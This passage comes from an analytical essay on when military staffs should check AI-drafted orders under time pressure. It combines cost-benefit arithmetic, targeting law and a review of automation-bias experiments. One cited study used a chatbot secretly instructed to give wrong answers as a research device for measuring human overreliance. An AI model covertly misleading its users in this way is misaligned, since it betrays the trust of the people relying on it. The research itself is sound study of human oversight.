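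*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) is the closest recent work. It presents a mathematical model of a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI, or give it to an AI and check the result. The paper values a check by multiplying the chance of an AI error, the chance of detecting it and the gain from correcting it, then subtracting the time and effort of checking. It also allows for the worker's correction being wrong. If one correction in four fails, the check on the movement table whose errors would lose more time is worth 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.75 × 20 − 1), or 1.26 battalion-hours instead of 1.71. The check is still worthwhile, but by a much smaller margin.

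In the model, the worker and the institution have different stakes. In the main example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 points to the worker and 26 to the institution, and the institution counts only 0.3 of the worker's effort. A rational worker will therefore skip checks that the institution would want. The captain who drafted the table at three in the morning is in much the same position, since he has to do the check himself and the battalions bear most of the loss. The commander can narrow the gap by setting L for the main products himself.

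### Checking for a shorter time

So far the staff has chosen between a 20-minute check and none. Huang and colleagues let the worker choose how much effort to spend, and assume that each extra minute finds fewer errors than the one before. For the movement table, suppose a check finds errors at a steadily falling rate and has caught nine in ten after 20 minutes. With a loss of 20 battalion-hours, the best check lasts about 13 minutes and catches 77 percent of errors. Its net gain is 0.82 battalion-hours, against 0.71 for the full 20 minutes. With a loss of 8, where the full check loses time overall, a four-minute check saves about as much time as it takes. If the value of time triples, the best check shrinks to about three minutes when the loss is 20, and no check is worthwhile when it is 8.

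A short check is useful only if the checker can find a problem in the first few minutes. To discover that two vehicle columns will collide, someone has to know how many vehicles are in each and do the arithmetic, and four minutes may be only long enough to find the status report with those numbers.

A test designed to be quick works better than a long check cut short. Suppose a planner spends three minutes comparing every march time with distance divided by speed, and this catches 60 percent of errors. If the table passes, the chance that it contains an error falls from 10 percent to about 4 percent. That is below the 6 percent break-even rate, so the staff can release the table without the 20-minute check. The remaining errors are also likely to be harder to find, which makes the long check even less useful.

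*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026), a mathematical paper on verifying AI reasoning, derives the best policy for combining a quick signal with a slow check that settles the matter: accept an answer when the signal is clearly good, reject it when the signal is clearly bad, and run the slow check only in between. The staff's rule left out rejection, though a staff can throw a draft away and write the table by hand. If accepting a wrong table is 19 times as bad as having to do the full check, and discarding a right one is four times as bad, the staff should accept the table when the chance of error is below about 5 percent, discard it unread when the chance is above 75 percent, and check it otherwise.

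### Time pressure pushes both ways

A shortage of time raises v because each hour lost is a larger share of the time the battalions have left. It also weakens the check, because a tired, hurried officer catches fewer errors. Both effects favour skipping the check. Huang and colleagues add a third effect by limiting the worker's total time. Thorough checking and doing the task by hand can then both become impossible, however valuable they would have been, and workers shift towards delegating and checking less.

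But the units below are also short of time, and they are the ones who would have noticed the mistake. The company commander was able to ask who would go first on the shared route because the battalion held a rehearsal. When units have less time to notice an error and recover from it, L rises, which favours checking.

The movement table can show both effects. Suppose an error loses 4 battalion-hours if the subordinate units catch it before they move, and 44 if they don't. The average loss is 8 battalion-hours if they catch nine errors in ten, and 20 if they catch six in ten. The table keeps the chance of error at 0.1 and the repair at 1 battalion-hour, and its other amounts are also in battalion-hours.

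| Situation | Cost of check | Units catch the error | L | Check catches the error | Value of check | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal schedule | 1 | 90% | 8 | 90% | 0.63 | Skip |
| Rehearsal cancelled | 1 | 60% | 20 | 90% | 1.71 | Check |
| Rehearsal cancelled, time worth double | 2 | 60% | 20 | 90% | 1.71 | Skip |
| Units move on receipt of the order, time worth double | 2 | 20% | 36 | 90% | 3.15 | Check |
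| The same, with an exhausted checker | 2 | 20% | 36 | 50% | 1.75 | Skip |

The better choice changes in every row as the pressure grows, so "we had no time to check" isn't enough to show that skipping was right. In the last row, the staff could also have the exhausted checker stop after ten minutes. If that shorter check still catches half the errors, it costs 1 and is worth 1.75.

Checks lose value fastest when the delay hurts the battalions and they would have found the error themselves anyway. Checks gain value when the units will act on the order as soon as it arrives. Units often act this quickly on fragmentary orders during a fight, which are also the orders a staff has the least time for.

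### Several items and one budget

An operation order contains many things to check, and a staff usually has a fixed amount of time to check them. The staff should divide the value of each check by the minutes it takes, start with the highest result, and work down until time runs out. The figures below are again invented, and all assume a repair cost of 1.

| Item | Minutes | p | d | L | Value of check | Value per minute |
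|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start times | 5 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 30 | 1.38 | 0.28 |
| Movement table | 20 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 20 | 1.71 | 0.086 |
| Fuel figures | 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.81 | 0.081 |
| Enemy strength | 30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 20 | 1.52 | 0.051 |
| Radio frequencies | 15 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.24 | 0.016 |

With 35 minutes, the staff checks the first three items and gains 3.9 battalion-hours. The paragraph on enemy strength is the most likely to be wrong, but a staff that started there would have only five minutes left for the start times and would gain 2.9 battalion-hours. Checking that paragraph is slow and often fails because the answer is not in any of the staff's documents.

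If each minute of delay loses 0.05 battalion-hours, as in the movement-table example, the first four items are all worth checking, which takes 65 minutes. A staff that allows only 35 minutes for checking is acting as if each minute were worth more than 0.05 battalion-hours, and it should have a reason for doing so.

The items share inputs. The movement table and the fuel figures both depend on the number of vehicles, so confirming that number with the unit protects both. A check of a shared input should therefore rank higher on the list than any single item would justify.

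The ranking is only as good as the staff's idea of which items are likely to be wrong. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI systems that search for new knowledge, considers a system that generates many candidates but can verify only a few. It concludes that no general formula gives the best split between generating and verifying, because the answer depends on how well the system can rank its candidates. When checking takes much more resources than generating, the rate of discovery depends mainly on how fast someone can check. A staff whose software proposes thousands of options is also limited by how fast it can check them, so generating more will not help.

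For long lists of small facts, *BatteryLake* (2026) gives a way to calculate the error that remains. In this project, which collects data on how batteries age, software accepts the entries it is confident about and a person reviews the rest. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, the remaining error is the share of entries accepted automatically times the error rate among them. If an annex has 200 grid references and times, and the staff accepts 160 of them without review at an error rate of 2 percent, about three wrong entries will go out. But the staff would know that error rate only if it had already checked a good number of accepted entries.

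### Nobody knows p exactly

*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026), a statistical paper on when to pay for human review, first assumes that the AI's accuracy is known, then concedes that in practice people have to estimate it from cases with both an AI answer and a human-verified one. The same applies to the model's stated confidence. If a model labels a march time 99 percent certain, the staff learns little from the label until it has compared many such labels with the correct answers.

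Collecting enough cases to estimate the error rate takes a long time. The Louisiana brigade, for example, wrote three orders in its whole rotation. If the true error rate were 10 percent, three tables in a row would still be error-free 73 percent of the time. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below the 6 percent break-even in the movement-table example, a staff would have to check about 50 tables and find no errors.

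Uncertainty about p doesn't by itself favour checking. If the staff thinks p is equally likely to be 2 or 18 percent, the average is 10 percent, and only the average matters for a single decision. But the staff also learns from a check what to expect from the next draft, and the rule for a single draft omits that benefit. Early on, when a staff knows little about its tools, this benefit can justify checks that wouldn't be worthwhile for the current draft alone.

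An average can also hide bad batches. Papadakis, an inspection engineer who reviewed factory examples of Deming's rule in 1985, stressed that the rule holds only if someone monitors the process continuously and keeps out material made while it was out of control. SPC for Excel also warns that a factory that stops full inspection must still inspect enough to know that the process is stable. Model drafts easily break this condition, because a table drafted from complete status reports and one drafted from half a page of notes may look alike but have very different error rates.

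Baudin (2017), a manufacturing consultant, writes that factories usually accept proven items from trusted suppliers without inspection and inspect everything that is new. A new model version or a rewritten prompt is in effect a new supplier, and the staff's earlier experience is a much weaker guide after the change. Staffs that overestimate their tools will skip too many checks. Huang and colleagues find the same in their model, where workers who overestimate the AI delegate more and the institution does worse.

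### A check can miss the error, or make one

The value of 0.9 for d was also a guess. Huang and colleagues show how to estimate detection from real data, using chest X-rays that clinicians read with and without AI help. For one clinician, they counted a reading as correct only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. Across 38 cases, the AI alone was right 37 percent of the time, the clinician alone 45 percent, and the clinician with the AI 39.5 percent. In the model's terms, the clinician detected only about 9 percent of the AI's errors, and checking took about 60 percent as long as reading an X-ray from scratch. They present this as an illustration of the method, and it covers only one reader judged by a strict standard. If a staff's checker did as badly with the movement table, the check would be worth making at a loss of 20 only if more than half of all tables were wrong.

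Checking the arithmetic on a movement table is easier than reading an X-ray, so d should be higher for the table. The clinician example may be a better guide for the paragraph on what the enemy will do next.

Making a check quicker can also make it less thorough. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, had people look for faulty chocolate bars in images, with a simulated AI that marked the suspected location of the fault in half of the experiment. The marks made people faster, but when a mark was in the wrong place, people spent less time searching the rest of the image and missed more of the real faults. A tool that highlights the doubtful lines in an order would save time in the same way, but it might leave the other lines almost unchecked.

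Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that an explanation helps only when checking it is much easier than doing the task. A movement table that lists the vehicle count, speed and spacing behind each time meets that condition, but a paragraph of fluent reasoning probably doesn't. Whether people weigh effort against benefit in this way is a separate question from whether they should.

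The rule also assumes that a check never does harm. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) distinguishes accepting a wrong answer from rejecting a correct one and sets a limit on each mistake. Müller and colleagues cite evidence that people who cross-check an automated system often overrule it when it is right. This could happen in a headquarters if the model used the fragmentary order that moved a boundary, but the checker is working from the division's original order. The checker would see the difference and change the draft back to the old boundary.

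Suppose checking introduces an error into 2 percent of correct tables, and each new error wastes the same 20 battalion-hours. Nine tables in ten are correct, so the expected harm is 0.9 × 0.02 × 20 = 0.36 battalion-hours, and the value of the check falls from 1.71 to 1.35. At about 4 percent, the check is no longer worth doing. As drafts improve, checkers have more correct tables to spoil and fewer errors to find. They can avoid most of this harm by raising any difference with the drafter and looking up the latest order before changing anything, which adds a few minutes to t.

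### Losses that have no price in hours

On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, an American missile hit a school in Minab, in the south of the country, and killed almost 170 people, most of them children. Defence officials quoted in RecentlyHeard's *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade Hegseth To Change Course* said the US government had information that the former military building had become a school, but that this never reached the strike's planners. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) says the strike should be investigated as a war crime. Neither source attributes the strike to an AI draft or a rushed check. The strike is an example of a loss that cannot be repaired or measured in battalion-hours.

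One could still use the formula with a very large loss. If a wrong grid reference would lose the equivalent of 1,000 battalion-hours, and the check takes one battalion-hour and catches nine errors in ten, the break-even error rate is about 0.1 percent. A staff would need around 2,700 checked drafts without an error before it had good grounds to believe that its rate was lower. No brigade has that record, so even the formula would almost never justify skipping such a check. Its weakness is that someone under pressure can always enter a smaller loss or a more optimistic error rate.

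The best argument for still weighing these losses against the time saved is that delay also kills people. A battalion that loses an hour of digging may lose soldiers as a result, and commanders already weigh losses against results when they ask whether a course of action is acceptable. Refusing to compare the risks would only hide the choice. This is a fair point about risks to a commander's own troops, including the risk that one unit fires on another. But it is a reason for the commander to decide openly, knowing both risks, and not for a planner to decide for him by leaving a boundary unchecked.

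Attacks that might hit civilians are different because the law already governs the check. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires planners to "do everything feasible to verify" that a target is military. Queguiner, writing in a Red Cross journal, treats the article as the main source on precautions in attack. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but its Law of War Manual has included a similar duty since 2023, along with a presumption that people and objects are civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise.

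Time is one of several considerations under this duty. In *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, Voss (2023) explains that decision-makers may consider the time and resources reasonably available, the military advantage, the risk to friendly forces and the risk to civilians if they are wrong. The manual also lets them act "at the speed of relevance" on the information they have when there is no time to gather more, a point the US Department of Defense emphasised when it announced the change. Voss notes that this weighing looks quantitative but that in practice nobody can attach numbers to the values. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, also reject the idea that the law sets one fixed level of certainty for every attack.

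There is dispute over how far military convenience may limit the duty to take precautions. A writer for the law and policy site Just Security objected that an earlier version of the manual let commanders drop precautions whenever they put the mission at risk. The pressure to save minutes is likely to grow. Revised American targeting doctrine expects AI to "increase the tempo of operations" but also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

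A staff can take such items out of the ranking. It first sets aside the time needed to verify targets, no-strike locations, and the boundaries and fire control lines that keep friendly units from shooting at each other, then applies the break-even rule to the time that remains. If the protected checks don't fit, the planner tells the commander, who can delay the strike, take it out of the order, or accept the risk if the law leaves that to his judgement. In the 35-minute budget above, ten minutes of protected checks would leave 25 minutes, enough to check the start times and the movement table, and the fuel figures would go out unchecked.

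AI may enlarge the protected part as well as squeeze it. *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a post from West Point's Lieber Institute for the law of war, notes that the meaning of "feasible" has changed with new ways of gathering and combining information. If a tool can compare every target in an order with the current no-strike list in two minutes, a staff will find it much harder to argue that it had no time to check.

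## Do people check less when time is short, and does it hurt their decisions?

A staff that followed the break-even rule would check less under time pressure in some cases and more in others. Experiments on whether people behave this way began long before language models. Researchers usually give people a task and an automated aid that is sometimes wrong, cut the time for some of them, and record how often they follow the aid and how often they end up right.

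In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues had people look for targets in a simulated drone task, with an aid that recommended an answer. They varied the time available and the aid's reliability. People who were short of time depended on the aid more than people who had time to evaluate its recommendations. This improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was unreliable. Rice and colleagues suggested that a deadline might stop people from ignoring good advice.

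The outcome depends on how reliable the aid is, as an invented example shows. Suppose a person working alone is right 80 percent of the time with ample time and 70 percent when rushed. With the aid, he accepts its answer without checking it in 40 percent of cases when he has ample time, and in 70 percent when rushed if time pressure makes him more dependent on it.

| Share of right answers | Aid right 95% of the time | Aid right 60% of the time |
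|---|---|---|
| At leisure | 86% | 72% |
| In a hurry, no more dependent than before | 80% | 66% |
| In a hurry and more dependent | 87.5% | 63% |

Relying more on the aid helps when the aid is right more often than the hurried person, which here means more than 70 percent of the time. This calculation assumes that the person cannot tell good advice from bad, so which advice they follow is random. If they could tell, they would do better than any figure in the table.

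Earlier work had found that operators with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone, while hurried operators complied with it and matched or beat it. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) found that the deadline helped less when the targets were easy to find. This makes sense, since someone who finds the target easily has little to gain from the aid.

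### Worse than the aid alone

Rieger and Manzey (2020) did not find even this limited benefit. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, people screened X-ray images of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds, alone or with an aid of high or low reliability. In the first experiment, people received the advice before inspecting the image, and the shorter limit hurt their performance with or without an aid. In the second, they received it after their own inspection, and the shorter limit hurt only the people without an aid. Time pressure did not improve results in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

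Most studies record only the final answer, so they show whether people agreed with an aid but not whether they checked it first. In a second study, Rieger and Manzey, in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, recorded the search as well. Participants looked for letters hidden in a simulated medical image and had to move a mouse over the image to see each part. They searched less when time was short, and also when they had a highly reliable aid. The deadline made people worse at telling images with a target from images without one, but only when they had no aid. At every level of time pressure, the aid alone did better than the person and the aid together.

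In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) gave 45 novices either five or ten seconds to search each image. After a glimpse of the whole bag, participants saw it only through a mouse-controlled window that covered about 6 percent of the picture. The five-second group detected fewer weapons and uncovered less of the bags without weapons. An aid that was 85 percent reliable made results worse overall, which Rieger and colleagues attributed to its moderate reliability.

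The aid was right 85 percent of the time overall, but it was more reliable when it showed "no threat" than when it showed a threat. In each block of 60 images it raised eight false alarms and missed one weapon, so it was right 22 of the 23 times it showed "no threat" and 29 of the 37 times it showed a threat. A screener who knew this could have spent less time on the bags marked safe and more on the others. An AI-drafted order is probably also more reliable in some parts than in others, so one overall error rate would be a poor guide to what to check.

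### Military tasks under a deadline

*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 2009) describes an MIT experiment in which sixteen participants, mostly students, planned missile strikes. They matched Tomahawk cruise missiles to missions, either by hand or by calling up a plan from the software. In one scenario they had five minutes. In the other, new orders reversed the priority of the missions after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to replan. The odds of calling on the software doubled in the hurried scenario (95 percent confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42), but neither the quality of the plans nor the participants' working method changed significantly.

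This is the closest of the older experiments to staff planning, but it could not have shown the harm of accepting a faulty plan unchecked. The software always gave each mission a missile with the right navigation equipment and warhead, so its plans were always workable, though sometimes second-best. With only 16 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate change in quality.

Several participants said afterwards that they should have used the software when the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think straight. Others avoided it throughout because the researchers had described its plans as less than optimal, and they thought they could do better by hand. The best result in the hurried scenario came from a participant who called up a new plan, judged it good enough, and improved it by changing one pair of missiles.

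In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels played drone operators who had 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without a recommendation from an AI. They attacked in 96 percent of the scenarios where an attack was clearly justified and 2 percent of those where it was clearly wrong. In the hard scenarios, an attack would kill enemies but endanger civilians or infrastructure, while holding back might expose allied troops. Participants attacked in 60 percent of these.

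Salatino and colleagues expected the four-second limit to make people rely more on the AI and so change their decisions. The only effect on attack rates they report came from the type of scenario. They do not give the AI's accuracy or say how often people followed it, so we cannot tell whether anyone accepted bad advice. Participants also rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 to 100. The average fell slightly, from 75.2 without the AI to 69.1 with it, and from 73.3 at 15 seconds to 70.8 at four. An officer who feels less responsible for a decision may well check less, but the experiment did not measure checking.

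In another vehicle task, Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice on which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission (*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*). People with 12 seconds used the advice less accurately and found the work harder. According to Salatino and colleagues, people with 12 seconds also caught fewer of the aid's errors. Giving people more information about the basis of the advice improved accuracy, but not enough to offset the loss from the shorter limit. That information also takes time to read.

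### Judging before or after seeing the advice

Rieger and Manzey's first study suggested that people resist time pressure better if they look for themselves first. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) used logic puzzles to test the effect of the order in which people make a judgement and receive advice. Participants played doctors who applied a set of rules to a sick alien's symptoms and prescribed one medicine. Some received the AI's recommendation and a short explanation before deciding, some received them after making a first decision, some never received them, and some had a mixture of these conditions.

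In the larger experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with timers on the screen or without. Under time pressure, people who saw the recommendation first worked faster than the others and followed the AI more often when it was wrong (overreliance). Without time pressure, the order made no such difference.

An earlier experiment with 159 people switched the timer on and off between four five-minute blocks. People changed how they worked when they first faced the timer, and mostly kept the new approach after it was removed. Habits formed under time pressure may persist after the pressure ends, or people may just have settled on a method for the puzzles.

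Swaroop and colleagues also found that people who followed a lot of wrong advice in the first half of a session tended to do so again in the second half. In an exploratory analysis of the mixed condition, people who overrelied less were more accurate than the AI alone or people without AI. Some people can therefore improve on the AI's accuracy even when the group's average doesn't show it.

The evidence on trained experts comes from pathology. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, had 28 experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images. Working alone, they had an average error of 13.6 percentage points without the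 countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI estimate, the average errors were 11.7 and 12.2.

The AI helped on average, but it also misled people. Some genetic tests need at least 25 percent tumour cells, and Rosbach and colleagues counted the cases in which an expert's own estimate was on the correct side of that threshold but moved to the wrong side after the expert saw a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 38 of 560 estimates, or about 7 percent, 19 with the countdown and 19 without. In 29 cases, experts moved from the wrong side to the correct one after seeing the AI's estimate.

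Errors in the misled cases averaged 19.4 points without the countdown and 27.8 with it, and the researchers concluded that time pressure makes the bias more severe but not more frequent. With only 19 cases in each condition and widely varying errors, a gap of that size could easily be chance. The AI may not have caused some of the 38 cases. An expert who estimates the same image twice will sometimes fall on different sides of the cutoff, and no group made both estimates without an AI.

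The stronger result is that people moved further towards the AI's advice under the countdown. Reliance rose from 0.49 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure). That scale counts movement in any direction, so estimates that merely became more erratic would also score higher. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues largely avoided this problem by reanalysing the data with a model that weighs each expert's first estimate against the AI's. The AI's figure counted for nearly as much as the expert's own, and for more under the countdown. Experts with more professional experience relied on it less.

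### Language models and the clock

The aids in these experiments gave a single verdict or number, whereas a language model can respond to any question and write the whole product. Three studies from 2026 examined how people use language models when time is short.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 485 people reasoning questions that invite an obvious but wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. For each question, 228 participants had 30 seconds and 257 had no limit. Both groups opened the chatbot for about half the questions. When it was wrong, participants who had opened it followed its answer 74.6 percent of the time without a limit and 72.3 percent with one.

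The deadline didn't make people more likely to follow wrong answers, perhaps because people with unlimited time already followed three in four of them, but it did lower scores. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly. Regular users are people who opened the chatbot at least twice.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, on one question without the chatbot | 46.9 | 32.6 |
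| Regular users, chatbot right | 80.0 | 71.3 |
| Regular users, chatbot wrong | 20.4 | 12.1 |

Based on these figures, regular users with no time limit would have matched the unaided score if the chatbot were right about 44 percent of the time. With a 30-second limit, 35 percent would have been enough, because the deadline hurt unaided people more. These estimates are rough, since people chose for themselves whether to use the chatbot regularly, and Shaw and Nave counted unanswered questions as wrong. But they show how a deadline can justify relying more on an aid even as it makes everyone's answers worse.

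*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) used a task much more like a staff estimate. Each of 393 people played a city councillor deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused. They had seven documents of varying relevance and trustworthiness, and 10 or 30 minutes to write a reasoned decision. Some could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for the whole time, some only during the first third, some only during the last third, and some not at all. The table shows the average essay score, which rewarded valid arguments and the use and evaluation of sources.

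| Access to the chatbot | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

Having the chatbot from the start seems to have helped people who had ten minutes and hindered people who had 30. The overall reversal is statistically strong, but few of the comparisons between individual groups are. At ten minutes, the two groups with early access did reliably better than the group with late access, but not reliably better than people with no chatbot. At 30 minutes, no two groups differed reliably.

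Zhi and colleagues planted no errors, and the chatbot did not misrepresent the documents in their tests, so the study does not show whether people would have caught a mistake. When they had 30 minutes instead of ten, people who began without the chatbot looked at many more documents while writing, but people who had it from the start looked at hardly any more. With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout judged the trustworthiness of the sources correctly 34 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for people without it. A commander who extends the deadline therefore cannot assume that the staff will spend the extra time going back to the sources.

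The longest tasks were programming jobs in *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), in which 40 experienced freelance developers built small web applications in either one hour or four, using whatever AI tools they liked. The researchers recorded every keystroke and click, used software to divide the work into steps, and estimated how many steps an average person would have needed without AI. A developer who took 12 steps when the estimate was 20 had offloaded 8 of 20, a score of 0.4. The average score was 0.45 with one hour and 0.31 with four. Developers with one hour also reused more of the AI's output directly and went back and forth with the tool less.

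This is the best evidence that people rely on AI more when the deadline is hours away instead of seconds. But Padmakumar and colleagues were trying to validate their score, and they assumed from earlier research that time pressure increases reliance. They took the higher score in the one-hour group as evidence that the score works, which makes it weaker evidence that the assumption was right. Two simpler measures, the share of AI code kept and the developers' own reports of mental effort, did not differ significantly between the groups. The score can also rise either because a developer stops testing the code or because they let the AI type it, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean less checking.

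Developers with high scores tended to understand the finished code poorly. A few had fairly high scores and still understood it well, and they had used the AI to learn about parts of the job that were new to them.

### Why the results conflict

The aid's reliability explains much of the disagreement, but only when considered alongside how well people do without the aid. A deadline helps when it stops people from overruling an aid that is better than they are, as it did for the hard-to-find targets. That benefit isn't possible when the aid is no better than the person, and Rieger and colleagues point out that even highly reliable support may not help a screener who is already as good.

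Whether it is better to get advice before or after making a judgement depends on how long the advice takes to use. A luggage screener who has already looked at the bag needs only a moment to see a recommendation, but a councillor who gets a chatbot for the last three minutes of ten has to type questions, read the answers and rewrite the essay. Of the people who got the chatbot that late, 38 percent said they had been unable to use it effectively. Judging first protects people against wrong advice if they have time to judge and then use the advice, but otherwise they may neither finish their judgement nor get useful advice.

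The third cause is the difficulty of the check. A person with five seconds to examine a cluttered X-ray cannot search the whole bag, so time pressure removes part of the check even if they intend to do all of it. The alien puzzles had rules that anyone could apply in full, and people who followed a wrong recommendation there had mostly skipped a check they could have done. The pathologists had only their own eyes to rely on. Some checks on a movement table are quick and others are slow.

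People also start from different levels of trust. In *Under Pressure*, a master's thesis by van Rossum (2025), 74 people judged patterns resembling QR codes with advice from either an AI or a person. The advice was right 60 or 80 percent of the time. With enough time, people tended to go against the less accurate AI's advice. Time pressure reduced this tendency but did not make them rely more on the more accurate AI. Time pressure can therefore increase agreement in an experiment whose participants start out sceptical, but make no difference in one whose participants already accept three wrong answers in four.

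The studies measure reliance in different ways. The MIT team counted calls to the software, Rosbach and colleagues measured movement towards a number, Swaroop and colleagues counted wrong recommendations that people followed, and Padmakumar and colleagues counted steps saved. All four measures rose under time pressure, but two of them can rise without anyone accepting an error. The share of wrong answers that people followed in Shaw and Nave's study did not rise, and neither did the number of misled pathologists.

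### From seconds to hours

Most of these deadlines are far shorter than any in a headquarters, so the size of their effects is a poor guide to staff work. A staff with six hours decides what to leave out, while a screener with 4.5 seconds runs out of time. A staff can also give the movement table to one officer and the fuel figures to another, or telephone the battalion about its vehicles, and none of the participants could do anything similar.

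In most of the experiments, participants also couldn't use the time they saved for anything else. In the luggage study, the next image came up as soon as a participant pressed a key, so skipping a search only ended the session sooner. A staff officer who skips a check can spend that time on the wargame. The alien puzzles are closer to a staff's situation because participants had to treat as many patients as they could before their shift ended, and could use a minute saved on one patient to treat the next. Those puzzles also showed more overreliance under time pressure when advice came first, and this finding is the most likely to carry over because the design best matches a staff's situation.

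The material is different too. An aid that outputs "threat" or "no threat" gives people one claim to accept or reject. An AI-drafted order contains hundreds, and an officer may check the start times thoroughly but never look at the radio frequencies. His reliance then depends on which claims he checks, which none of these experiments measured.

Some of the differences suggest that staffs would do better than the participants. Officers know their field, and experience made the pathologists less reliant on AI. An error in an order also has consequences that an error in a puzzle lacks. Other differences suggest that staffs would do worse. They work through the night and face repeated deadlines for days. An officer may also receive the model's draft before he has formed his own view of the problem.

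The arithmetic of reliability is the same at any time scale. Over hours as well as seconds, people given less time probably do less of the work themselves and take more from the AI. The one-hour and four-hour programming jobs support this, but they come from a single study of 40 people. We don't know how many errors a hurried staff would let through, because Shaw and Nave planted errors in tasks that took seconds, while Padmakumar and colleagues studied tasks that took hours and had no planted errors.

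### What a direct test would need

A direct test would give trained officers an AI-drafted order containing a known number of planted errors. These could be the ones on the Louisiana brigade's list: a wrong unit designation, an inverted phase line, a march time that is wrong by 40 minutes, and an invented name for a control measure. The order should also include two or three harder errors, such as a supporting position with a hill in front of it. Each officer would have the source documents and a wargame to prepare for, so an hour spent checking would leave an hour less for preparation.

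The organisers would then vary the time. Zhi and colleagues chose their limits after finding in a pilot that people without a deadline took about 20 minutes. A staff test could likewise time a full check first, then give one group half as long. Each officer should work under only one limit, because people in the alien puzzles kept their hurried habits after the timer was removed, and the MIT participants did better in their second scenario than their first. A third group should check the same draft under a human author's name, which would show whether officers treat AI drafts differently or check every draft less when they are busy.

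The number of officers does not have to be large. Suppose unhurried officers catch 80 percent of the planted errors and hurried ones catch 60 percent. If the errors were independent, about 82 in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. But a tired officer tends to miss several errors in the same draft, so they are not independent. With ten errors per draft and a moderate correlation of 0.2 between them, each group needs about 230 errors, or 23 officers. The two main groups would need 46 officers in total, fewer than the 61 students in Weist's exercise. Detecting smaller differences would take many more people, and so would including the third group.

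Varying the error rate would be more expensive but more informative. One set of drafts could contain a single error and another set ten, and officers could see the tool's record on earlier drafts. Sensible officers would check the set with ten errors much harder. If they checked both sets equally, the deadline would matter less than their failure to use what they knew about the tool. The experiment could also vary the stakes. Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026), in *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, have registered an experiment that varies the penalty for wrong answers. They expect people to pay more for access to an AI when the penalty is higher.

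The test should log which documents each officer opens and for how long, because a count of caught errors doesn't distinguish an officer who checked and missed an error from one who never looked. It should also count the correct lines that officers made wrong. The organisers would have to score the wargame too, because an officer who misses two wrong radio frequencies but finds the flaw in the main attack may have used his time well.

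## Is accepting unchecked output a bias or a sensible choice?

Suppose an officer releases an AI-drafted movement table that turns out to be wrong. He may have left it unchecked because he decided the hour was better spent on the wargame. Or he may have looked at the vehicle count in the battalion's status report and failed to notice that it contradicted the table. A quicker check might have changed the first decision, but it would do little for an officer who believes he has already checked.

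Researchers have evidence for both explanations. In some experiments, people seem to weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. In others, they look at evidence that contradicts the output but do not take it in.

### Weighing effort against reward

Vasconcelos and colleagues started from an idea in behavioural economics, that people choose how hard to think. Someone given an AI's answer can solve the task himself, verify the answer, or just accept it. People pick the strategy whose accuracy and reward seem most worth the effort and time, often without noticing that they are choosing. Accepting takes almost no effort, so it should become less common as checking gets easier or a right answer brings a larger reward.

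The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of a maze's four exits led out. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, close to the 83.5 percent accuracy of people working alone in pilots. Some participants also saw the AI's route, either drawn on the maze or written out as directions ("left, up, right"). When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the route would find the mistake. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

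| What the researchers changed | Size of maze | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
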